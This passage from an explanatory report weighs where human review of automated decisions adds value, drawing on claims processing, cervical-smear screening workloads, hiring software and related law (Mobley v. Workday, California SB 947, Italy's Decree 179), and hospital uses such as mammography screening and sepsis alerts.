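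The office also needs a safe default for when the software fails or nobody answers an alert. Crootof and colleagues give "return home" and "stop movement" as examples for machines. American trains have a system that stops them automatically to prevent an accident, which works because a stationary train is usually safe. A plane can't stop in mid-air, so some aircraft let the software override the pilot when there is too little time for a human to react. For someone already receiving housing benefit, a safe default might be to keep paying last month's amount.

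Staff can also agree on rules for emergencies while they still have time to think. After Three Mile Island, American regulators required some applicants for reactor permits to set up a programme for improving their emergency procedures, crisis management and operator training. An operator with two minutes to act can then follow a procedure that others spent months writing. The claims office could decide in the spring what to do if its software goes down on the day rents are due. The plan won't fit an emergency that nobody foresaw, so someone still needs the authority to depart from it.

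The railway rules also require companies to write down what they assume about the people who will operate a system, so that they can later compare those assumptions with experience. Companies must log hazards, and they must design controls that make it easy to recover from a mistake. The claims office could record its assumptions that a check takes ten minutes and corrects 60% of errors. If checks corrected only 20%, the office would need to change its plan for choosing which claims to review.

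A second system can check the first. Suppose each is right on 90% of claims and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 90 claims a day (18%) and are both wrong on five. The three reviewers could check all 90 disagreements and still have time for the random sample of 18. But if the developers trained both systems on the same past decisions, both might be wrong on 6% of claims. They would then disagree on only 40 claims a day, and 30 errors would go out because both systems agreed on them.

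Finally, the office can look for past mistakes and correct them. When a smear laboratory finds cancer or a serious abnormality, it must review all the patient's negative smears it still has from the previous five years. If it finds a discrepancy that affects her current care, it must notify her doctor and issue an amended report. If a claims office discovers that its software misreads one kind of tenancy agreement, it could search its old refusals for that kind of agreement and pay what it owes. Having to pay for its errors also gives an organisation a reason to prevent them. Compensation is a poor substitute for checking beforehand when the harm is an eviction or a missed cancer, so the office should save its reviewers' time for decisions that could cause such serious harm.

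Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that the railway and nuclear rules are costly and may be harder to justify where mistakes don't kill people. A claims office wouldn't need the 563 pages of guidelines that American regulators use for the screens, alarms and controls in nuclear plants. But limits, defaults and a log of faults cost little compared with hiring 11 more reviewers.

### Finding out whether review works

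The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but a low rate can mean that the software is good, that reviewers aren't reading the files, or that they are afraid to disagree. Many American states make doctors consult a risk score before they prescribe opioids. The company behind the score insists that it doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis, but Crootof and colleagues explain that a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution. A target for overrides would create a different distortion, because reviewers could meet it by changing decisions at random.

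The accuracy of overrides is more informative, but it leaves out the errors that a reviewer missed. Someone who overrides ten blatant mistakes and approves 90 other mistakes has perfect override accuracy. The office may also never learn the right answer, especially for claims it refused.

Time per case can show that a reviewer skipped a check, because nobody reads a 30-page file in 20 seconds, but a long time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the file, which may have been left open on the screen. An average can also hide rushed reviews, since reviewers who spend 18 minutes on half their files and two minutes on the rest average ten minutes per file.

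An office can plant errors to test a reviewer on cases where it already knows the right answer. It puts a false recommendation among the real ones, such as a refusal based on a misread date, records whether the reviewer corrects it, and withdraws it before any letter goes out. In the meal experiment, the researchers likewise chose every mistake the AI would make. The office also has to count how often the reviewer overturns recommendations it knows are correct, because otherwise she could get a perfect score by overriding everything.

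Small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be from about 48% to 86%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, because whoever invents them can only use kinds of mistake the office already knows about. Copying errors from the random sample would make them more realistic. Planted errors also give reviewers more reason to stay alert, so the results will exaggerate how well they would do if the planting stopped.

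A colleague can also reread the file as a check, but she may miss the same things. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rereading finds only 30% of the abnormal smears the first reader missed. If the same were true of claims, an office that found ten errors by rereading would have about 33 in total.

### Whether the saved time goes into more cases

If reviewers now need seven minutes per claim instead of ten, a manager may give them more claims. The best evidence on this objection comes from smear reading, because machines took over part of the work and regulators counted the slides.

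The ThinPrep Imaging System picks out 22 small areas of each slide for a human reader. If the reader finds nothing abnormal in them, she can pass the slide without looking at the rest. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the legal maximum was 100 slides a day before such machines existed, and that regulators set it at 200 for this one in 2003. In the trial behind that figure, one reader averaged 230 slides a day. According to Elsheikh and colleagues, that reader had worked at the slides for only four and a half hours a day, and the researchers had scaled the count up to an eight-hour day.

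Elsheikh and colleagues tested what happens as readers speed up. For eight weeks, three readers used the machine without having to check the clerks' typing. At first they worked at their usual speed. They were then asked to go as fast as they felt was safe, and finally to aim about 15% higher, though this target was not compulsory.

| | Usual speed | Final two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 88 | 118 |
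| Minutes a slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides read in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Abnormal slides found | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Share of abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The readers were comfortable at the usual speed when they didn't have to do the clerical work. Later they ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them read the whole slide, and two of them used timers. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had noticed yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They weren't short of time, since they ran out of slides before their shifts ended, but they had imposed the target on themselves as a quota.

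This was a small study without a control group, and the rise in missed abnormalities could be due to chance. The figures for individual readers imply that they found 8.6% of slides abnormal in the final weeks, not 8.3%, though that is still a clear fall. But Elsheikh (2012) reports similar findings from another three readers using a different machine. In the wider literature, Elsheikh found that the ThinPrep machine consistently helped readers detect serious abnormalities at 60 to 103 slides a day, while studies at 140 to 160 showed no significant gain.

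People working without a machine can outperform those assisted by one if they have enough time. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* reviewed three large trials. Where people reading manually had at least six minutes a slide and read no more than 50 a day, machine-assisted reading was only 81% as sensitive to abnormalities as manual reading. Without those limits, it was 7% more sensitive. The laboratories may also have differed in other ways.

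These studies show that accuracy can fall when an organisation uses saved time to take on more work, but some may use it differently. The child-protection teams in the trial by Grimon and Mills, for example, seem to have spent the time they saved on closer reading rather than more investigations.

An organisation can protect time for judgement with a workload limit, but a limit easily becomes a target. The American rule on smears therefore forbids laboratories to use the maximum of 100 slides as a performance target. A supervisor also sets a personal limit for each reader, based partly on rechecking slides the reader judged negative, and reassesses it at least every six months. The right number remains unsettled. PathologyOutlines lists daily limits of 32 slides in the United Kingdom, 70 in Australia and 80 in Canada, and proposed New York standards from the Wadsworth Center (2026) would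 allow 80 cervical slides.

Laboratories now face the same choice with newer software. Murphy and colleagues, in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (2025), found that an AI system that gathers the most relevant cells into a gallery cut review time from 138 to 70 seconds a slide, with similar accuracy. That would save someone who reads 88 slides a day about 100 minutes, which she could spend reading 85 more slides or looking longer at the doubtful ones. A laboratory that wants her to look longer should limit how many slides she reads before it installs the system.

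## Which hiring and firing decisions should keep a person?

Employers can use software at every stage from placing a job advert to sending a dismissal letter. These stages differ greatly in how many decisions they involve and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose the claims office wants to hire one more employee. The table uses invented figures to show the differences.

| Stage | Cases | Human time per case | Who bears an error | Whether it comes to light |
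|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding applicants | 20,000 people who might see the advert | None | People who never hear of the job | Almost never |
| Screening | 400 applications | 5 minutes | The rejected applicant, and the office if few good ones remain | Seldom |
| Interviewing | 8 applicants | 1 hour | The applicant and the office | Mostly when the office hires the wrong person |
| Offer | 1 job | 2 hours | The runner-up and the office | Within months, if the new employee does badly |
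| Discipline and dismissal | 2 employees a year | 2 days | The employee, who loses her income, and the office | Often, because the employee objects |

Reading the 400 applications would take 33 hours, about four times as long as the interviews. Workday, which sells personnel software to employers, says it processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Reading that many at five minutes each would take more than 10,000 people working full-time.

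Employers have the same selective labels problem as bail courts, because they never see how rejected applicants would have done. A recruiter can therefore trust her judgement for years without seeing much evidence against it.

### Managers who overrule a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whom they liked. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer.

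The researchers then measured how often managers went against the ratings. They counted every pair in which a manager hired the lower-rated applicant and passed over the higher-rated one, and divided this by the largest possible number of such pairs to get an exception rate. Suppose a manager has five green and five yellow applicants for four jobs. If she hires three greens and one yellow, she has passed over two greens for that yellow, which makes two pairs. Hiring four yellows would have made 20 pairs, so her exception rate is 2/20, or 10%.

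Managers who made more exceptions ended up with hires who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. Their hires should have been better if they were making exceptions because they had noticed something useful. When managers passed over greens and the same firm hired them in a later month, those greens stayed about 8% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them. On average, then, these overrides did not improve on the recommendations.

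Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, and a manager might reasonably prefer a fast worker who leaves early. The researchers found no sign of this trade-off in the jobs where they could also measure output. But they didn't assign exception rates at random, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways. The result also comes from jobs that firms fill by the thousand, where they can base a test on data from many earlier employees, so it is a poor guide to choosing a finance director.

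### Who gets an interview

The case for having a person screen applications is strongest when applicants have had unusual careers. A recruiter may understand that one applicant left work for two years to look after her father, or that another learned bookkeeping by running a family shop. Software trained on past hires may score both applicants badly because few of those hires had similar histories.

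Human screeners also treat people unfairly. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points (around 9%) less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. The researchers couldn't see whether a person or software rejected each application, so software may have caused some of the gap.

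People can also write software that gives unfamiliar applicants a chance. Li, Raymond and Bergman, in *Hiring as Exploration*, built an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty:

screening score = predicted chance of success + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose a conventional applicant has a predicted chance of 12% and a bonus of 2 points, because the software has data on hundreds of people like her. Another applicant has a predicted chance of 9%, but her career is so unusual that her bonus is 6 points. The second applicant gets the interview because her total is 15 and the first applicant's is 14. Her result makes the software more certain about similar applicants, and if she does well, it also raises its estimate for them.

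Li and colleagues tested this on past applications for professional jobs at a large American company. About 10% of the people chosen by the company's recruiters were Black or Hispanic. A conventional algorithm and the exploring algorithm both found applicants who were more likely to be hired than the recruiters' choices, but the conventional one cut that share to about 5% or less, while the exploring one raised it above 20%.

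This was a simulation, and the company had never interviewed many of the people the algorithm would have picked, so the researchers had to estimate how those applicants would have done. "Success" also meant passing the company's own interviews and taking the job, which means any prejudice among the interviewers would have affected the measure. But the results weaken the claim that unusual applicants need a human screener. These applicants need someone to decide that the employer should take chances on unfamiliar people, and that person can decide this once for all 400 applications.

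Having a person review a biased algorithm's recommendations may do little to remove the bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at about the same rate. When the AI favoured one race, participants also favoured that race in up to 90% of cases.

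The 90% figure is the highest, and the participants weren't choosing future colleagues. The candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a weaker one, and people might resist more if it recommended someone clearly worse. But real shortlists contain many near-ties, and bias can decide those without making any single choice look wrong. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment also became careless when their AI was good, so professional experience may not prevent this carelessness.

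Better information may help more than a second reader. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for a junior software job either to ordinary CV screening or to a process that began with a structured video interview by an AI. Human interviewers, who did not know which route candidates had taken, then passed about 53% of those from the AI route and 29% of those from the CV route. The AI had answers to its questions while the CV screeners had only a document, so the experiment compares two ways of gathering information as well as two judges. It still suggests that the 33 hours spent reading CVs could do very little to identify good candidates.

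The same applies earlier, when an employer looks for applicants. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook job adverts and aimed them all at the same audience. Among the people Facebook's delivery system chose to show them to, 90% were men for lumber jobs and 85% were women for supermarket cashier jobs. Facebook has changed its system since then, but people still don't complain about adverts they never saw, and no recruiter could approve 20,000 decisions about whom to show an advert to. A person can help by setting the targeting rules and checking who saw the advert.

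For screening, a person can audit the software by interviewing a random sample of the applicants it rejected. Suppose a large employer holds 800 interviews a year and reserves 40 for this sample. If 12 of the 40 do well enough for an offer, compared with 300 of the other 760, the software is choosing only slightly better than chance (39% against 30%). With only 40 interviews, the true rate among rejected applicants could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%, so the employer would need to combine several years of results or reserve more interviews. Rereading the rejected applicants' CVs would take less time, but it would mostly show whether the auditor agrees with the software.

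### Many employers with one screener

If ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same screener with the same settings, it may reject the same 20% everywhere, so that one good applicant in five gets no interview even though each employer's error rate is unchanged.

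Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing an algorithm can harm employers too. In their model, firms hire one after another from the same pool. If they share a ranking, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistakes about the remaining applicants, whereas with a separate ranking it can find a good applicant whom the first overlooked. Hiring can therefore get worse overall when every firm adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each firm used before.

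Having a recruiter choose from the shortlist doesn't solve this, because she never sees the people the shared screener removed. Employers could use different criteria, or the exploring algorithm could reserve some interviews. Litigants are now disputing in court how similar the screeners are in practice.

### Interviews and offers

The usual reasons for using human interviewers are that they can follow up on an odd answer and persuade a good candidate to take the job. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this in *Voice AI in Firms* with 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or their choice of the two. In every group, human recruiters read or heard the interview results and used them with a standardised test to decide whom to hire.

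Applicants interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a person, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be employed a month later. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results. The AI's interviews drew out more information relevant to the job. Applicants accepted offers at about the same rate after either kind of interview, so the human interviewers had no visible advantage in persuading them. When applicants were given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

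This is strong evidence that a person needn't conduct a routine first interview. It is much weaker evidence on whether a person should make the decision afterwards, because no group had the AI decide. Persuading the candidate to accept may also matter more for an experienced surgeon with three offers than for a call-centre applicant who needs a job this month.

How an employer interviews may matter more than who asks the questions. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reviewed decades of studies and estimated that scores from structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and the same marking scheme, correlate at 0.42 with later job performance. The figure is 0.19 for unstructured interviews, which leave more to the interviewer's instincts. Squaring these correlations shows that structured interview scores account for about 18% of the variation in performance, and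 unstructured scores for under 4%.

The claims office might let a manager make the final choice but ask her to score candidates before she sees the software's ranking. It could record why she departs from the ranking and check a year later how those hires turned out. With one vacancy a year, though, it would never have enough cases to learn whether her exceptions help. A call centre that hires 500 people a year would have enough cases, and it should limit its managers' exceptions unless they turn out well.

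Employers also have reasons to keep a person at this stage even if the manager is no better a judge than the test. Someone has to negotiate the pay and answer for the choice, and a candidate may want to meet her future manager before accepting.

### Why rejected applicants seldom get a review

An employee facing dismissal usually knows what her employer accuses her of. She may have old appraisals, colleagues who saw what happened, and a union. Her manager has a record of her work and can compare it with the software's report. The office has only two such cases a year, so it can spend two days on each.

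A rejected applicant has almost none of this. She doesn't know who else applied or how the software assessed her CV. The employer has never seen her work and has little reason to look again, since it needs only one good candidate and probably has several. Even if it was wrong to reject her, she might not have got the job anyway. If eight equally good people compete for one job, a candidate who is wrongly screened out loses a one-in-eight chance of getting it. Few people would hire a lawyer over that, although the same error repeated across hundreds of applications could keep someone out of work for years.

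Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that use Workday. Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* reports that one rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. Rejected applicants often have no better evidence, but the timing proves little because a recruiter can schedule rejections and a simple rule can reject anyone without a required licence.

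### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley sued Workday in federal court in California in February 2023. He and the other plaintiffs argue that Workday's tools reject people disproportionately by race, age, sex or disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the others continue. For those, the plaintiffs have to show an unjustified difference in results but don't have to prove intent.

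The suit targets the software company rather than the employers. In June 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to have it dismissed. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a law firm's podcast, explains that she let applicants from outside California sue under California law because they allege that Workday develops and runs the tools there. She did not rule on whether the claims were true.

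The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 did. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked her to certify wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked her to break up the group bringing the age claim. By mid-November she had ruled on neither request, and she plans to hear arguments about the wider classes in March 2027.

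The plaintiffs say Workday applied common screening logic across its customers, so a court could decide once for everybody whether that logic discriminates. Workday replies that each customer sets up the software differently, and that nobody has shown its tools evaluated most of the applications. One disputed tool compares an applicant's skills with the job advert, and Workday says most customers never used it. Another rates how well an application fits the job, and a third searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest.

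If Workday is right about this, its customers are also less likely to repeat one another's mistakes. But most applicants would then have to sue alone. A single rejection can't show that a tool treats one group worse than another, and few applicants could afford the statistical analysis needed to show it.

Workday's defence also depends on people having made the decisions. In a brief quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". That may be accurate if an employer's recruiters read every application. But if they open only the 20 highest-rated of 400, the software in effect rejects the other 380, even if a recruiter later sends the rejection emails.

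### Where two new laws require a person

California and Italy both passed laws in the autumn of 2026 that require a person to take part in some employment decisions, but neither law requires this at screening.

California's SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, having vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. If an employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision. An employer may not use output that it can't corroborate or that its reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

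The corroboration requirement is weak because the reviewer can use personnel files or interviews with witnesses, but can also use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse system flags an employee for 40 idle minutes a day, and her manager confirms the finding by checking the same log. He would only learn that she spent the time training a new colleague if he asked someone. The employer must notify her when it tells her of its decision, and she can then request a description of her data, but the law doesn't require anyone to hear her side before the decision.

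An earlier draft would have required the reviewer to investigate independently, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). Legislators also weakened the bill by removing workers' right to sue under it and its protection against "deactivation", which is how platforms cut off drivers and couriers (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the final law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", but once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied with the law or didn't primarily rely on the system.

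Italy's Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 requires more. Under Article 41, in force since 23 October, a person with "effective and autonomous decision-making authority" must make final decisions about hiring, contract changes, performance assessments, discipline and dismissal, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Italy’s Legislative Decree No. 179 Addresses AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employees can't waive this requirement by consenting, and a dismissal that breaks it is void. Employees can also ask for a person to explain the decision and how far AI influenced it.

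But under the decree, finding and selecting candidates isn't a final decision, even when it removes someone from the process. Lawmakers added this exception after parliamentary hearings. In *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, an analysis in an Italian labour-law bulletin, Dagnino calls the exception pragmatic, because employers already screen applicants without human involvement. He also finds it hard to justify, since an applicant loses the job whether she is rejected at the start or the end. He asks whether software could cut the field to two people and recommend one to a manager, who would then make the required human decision.

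Fully automated screening can still be unlawful even where the exception applies. European data-protection law restricts decisions made solely by software if they seriously affect someone, although it allows some that are necessary for a contract. Anti-discrimination laws also apply, and the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk hiring systems.

The table compares the two laws with the human roles that the evidence supports.

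| Stage | Best-supported human role | SB 947 | Decree 179 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding applicants | Set the rules; audit who sees the advert | Not covered | No human decision required |
| Screening | Set the rules; audit rejections; hear appeals | Not covered | No human decision required |
| Interviewing | Set the questions and the marking scheme | Not covered | No human decision required to drop a candidate |
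| Offer | Decide, with advice, and track exceptions | Not covered | A person must decide |
| Discipline and dismissal | Decide, with advice; hear appeals | A person must corroborate, if the employer relied mainly on software | A person must decide |

Both laws cover dismissals, which should probably always involve a person. There are few cases, the harm is large, and people at work often know relevant facts that aren't in the software's data. None of the hiring studies tested dismissals, so the evidence is indirect, such as the finding that hotline staff caught wrong scores by checking other records. A manager may also judge unfairly, for instance because he dislikes the employee, in which case someone from another team should hear her appeal.

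Italy's rule on offers has weaker support if its aim is accuracy. Managers who overruled the job test made worse choices, and a manager choosing between two finalists can't correct an earlier error that removed the best applicant. The rule makes more sense as a way to hold someone accountable for the choice.

Screening affects the most people, and neither law requires a person to be involved in it, but requiring one to approve every rejection would be a poor remedy. A recruiter with two hours for 400 applications would have 18 seconds for each. Appeals would use her time better, because applicants could point out that the software missed a qualification or misread a date. If a tenth of the 392 rejected applicants appealed and she spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about six and a half hours.

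For that, an applicant needs to know why the software rejected her. The Italian decree gives workers a right to an explanation, but the lawyer Ettore Di Stefano says in Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026) that it isn't clear whether the right also covers applicants.

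## Which hospital decisions should keep a person?

Hospital decisions differ in how much time staff have to make them, from minutes to days, and in whether a mistake can be corrected later. If staff don't treat an infection in time, for example, the patient can die. The table compares four kinds of decision by the time available and whether mistakes can be corrected.

| Decision | Time available | Example of a mistake | Can anyone put it right? |
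|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a screening scan | Days | A radiologist misses a small cancer | Sometimes, if the next scan finds it early enough |
| Responding to an emergency alert | Minutes or hours | Staff dismiss a true alarm | Often not |
| Diagnosing and treating at the bedside | Minutes, often with later visits | A doctor prescribes the wrong drug | Often, if the patient comes back |
| Ending payment for further care | Days | An insurer stops paying for someone who can't yet walk | The money, but not the lost weeks of therapy |

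### Reading screening scans

In European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need a second reader. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI support.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists saw the score from the start, but the researchers told them to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading.

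Readers saw the score before they judged a scan, and the marks only afterwards. The researchers wanted the score to make readers quicker to suspect cancer in high-risk scans and slower to suspect it in low-risk ones.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
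| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The main test was whether AI support also led to more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and tend to be more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and this result did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers, but a difference of 11 cases could easily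 be due to chance.

In the trial, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than double reading did, but only 11 fewer cancers turned up in the following two years. Some of the other 65 were probably slow-growing cancers that double reading would have found at the next round. Others might never have harmed the woman, so treating them would have been needless. This is less likely for most of the extra cancers, because most were small invasive ones and the least aggressive kind of early growth did not increase. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

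The radiologists' overrides reduced the number of women called back in this trial. The AI labelled 655 scans as extra-high risk, and the researchers told the radiologists to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists called back only 39% of them. If they had followed every label, about 400 women would have come back for tests in addition to the 1,110 in their group who did.

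MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two without it for most scans. No group had the AI decide alone, so the trial did not measure how much that one radiologist adds. The hospitals also used a single AI system and 16 radiologists, nearly all with more than five years' experience reading these scans.

### Two opinions about the same image

In another large experiment, radiologists gained nothing on average from AI. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to judge from chest X-rays how likely various diseases were. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as test results and the treating doctor's notes.

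Seeing the clinical history made the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI's confidence was very high and reduced it when its confidence was low. They also improved accuracy among radiologists who were unsure and reduced it among those who were confident.

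Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, is also 3 to 1. She has learned little, so her estimate should hardly change. If she counts the prediction as separate evidence, she multiplies the two odds to get 9 to 1 and becomes 90% sure.

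In their model, the AI's advice can do harm when a radiologist counts the same evidence twice. Giving the AI too little weight can't make its advice harmful by itself, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction. They conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If radiologists could learn to combine the prediction with their own judgement properly, many more cases would be worth giving to both.

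The X-rays came from past patients. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five senior specialists. The AI dates from 2019, and a better one would strengthen the case for letting it decide alone, unless radiologists also became better at using it.

Radiologists may have gained more in MASAI partly because the AI marked suspicious areas on the mammogram, which they could check in seconds. An estimate such as a 40% chance of pneumonia doesn't show a radiologist where to look. MASAI also used the AI to decide which mammograms a second radiologist would read, and this didn't require the first radiologist to combine the AI's assessment with her own. Nobody has tested these explanations directly.

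Wrong suggestions can badly mislead even experienced radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

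| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment had no group without suggestions, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The fake AI was also wrong on 30% of the test cases, so a hospital can't use the results to estimate how many errors to expect from a good system. Experience protected readers only partly, since even the best readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI was wrong.

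Radiologists may follow a wrong "all clear" because they look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers typically caught 71% of cancers, but only 39% of those the AI had missed. They looked at those cancers less often and for less time. This is a risk for any programme that shows readers a low score before they start. MASAI did this, although there was no sign of serious harm in its interval cancers.

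Radiologists also change how they treat an AI as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill quickly. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year.

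The fall in overrides could mean that radiologists had learned the AI was usually right or that they had stopped checking. Deaths didn't change, which is reassuring, but a few missed clots would hardly affect the death rate of everyone who had a scan. Each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans a month, so the hospitals don't seem to have given them more time for each one. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted almost all of them. A hospital could compare the two groups by having a panel reread a sample of scans from each.

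### Emergency alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and a patient's chances can worsen within hours. Many hospitals run software that monitors each patient's records and alerts staff when the risk looks high. Staff then have little time to work out whether the software is right. In the PERFORM study, trainee doctors made more mistakes under time limits even without an AI.

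Some of these alerts have been poor. Sánchez cites a check in which one widely used sepsis model had an "area under the curve" of 0.63. This means that when one patient develops sepsis and another doesn't, the model gives the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a model sold by the medical-records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert level studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of these patients had sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 who did. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, which would take 80 minutes if each examination took ten.

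Doctors had also already suspected sepsis in most of those true cases. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts. A nurse who learns that most alerts are unhelpful has good reason to respond more slowly to the next one, which makes the few useful alerts less effective.

Better software may save lives if clinicians respond promptly. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) studied 6,877 patients whose sepsis the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill patients were, death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours. But response times were not randomised. Clinicians may confirm an alert fastest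 when the sepsis is easy to recognise, and those patients may do better anyway. The study is therefore moderate evidence that a faster response helps, and it doesn't compare the alert with having no alert.

American regulators treat the lack of time as a reason to examine the software itself. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance from the Food and Drug Administration on which programs count as medical devices. The law firm Covington explains that a program escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

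- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that she needn't rely mainly on the program.

The January 2026 revision applies the fourth condition to programs meant for time-critical decisions. The FDA considers that the clinician may be unable to review the basis for such a program's advice, so the program stays under device regulation. The 2022 version also kept these programs under device regulation, but under the third condition.

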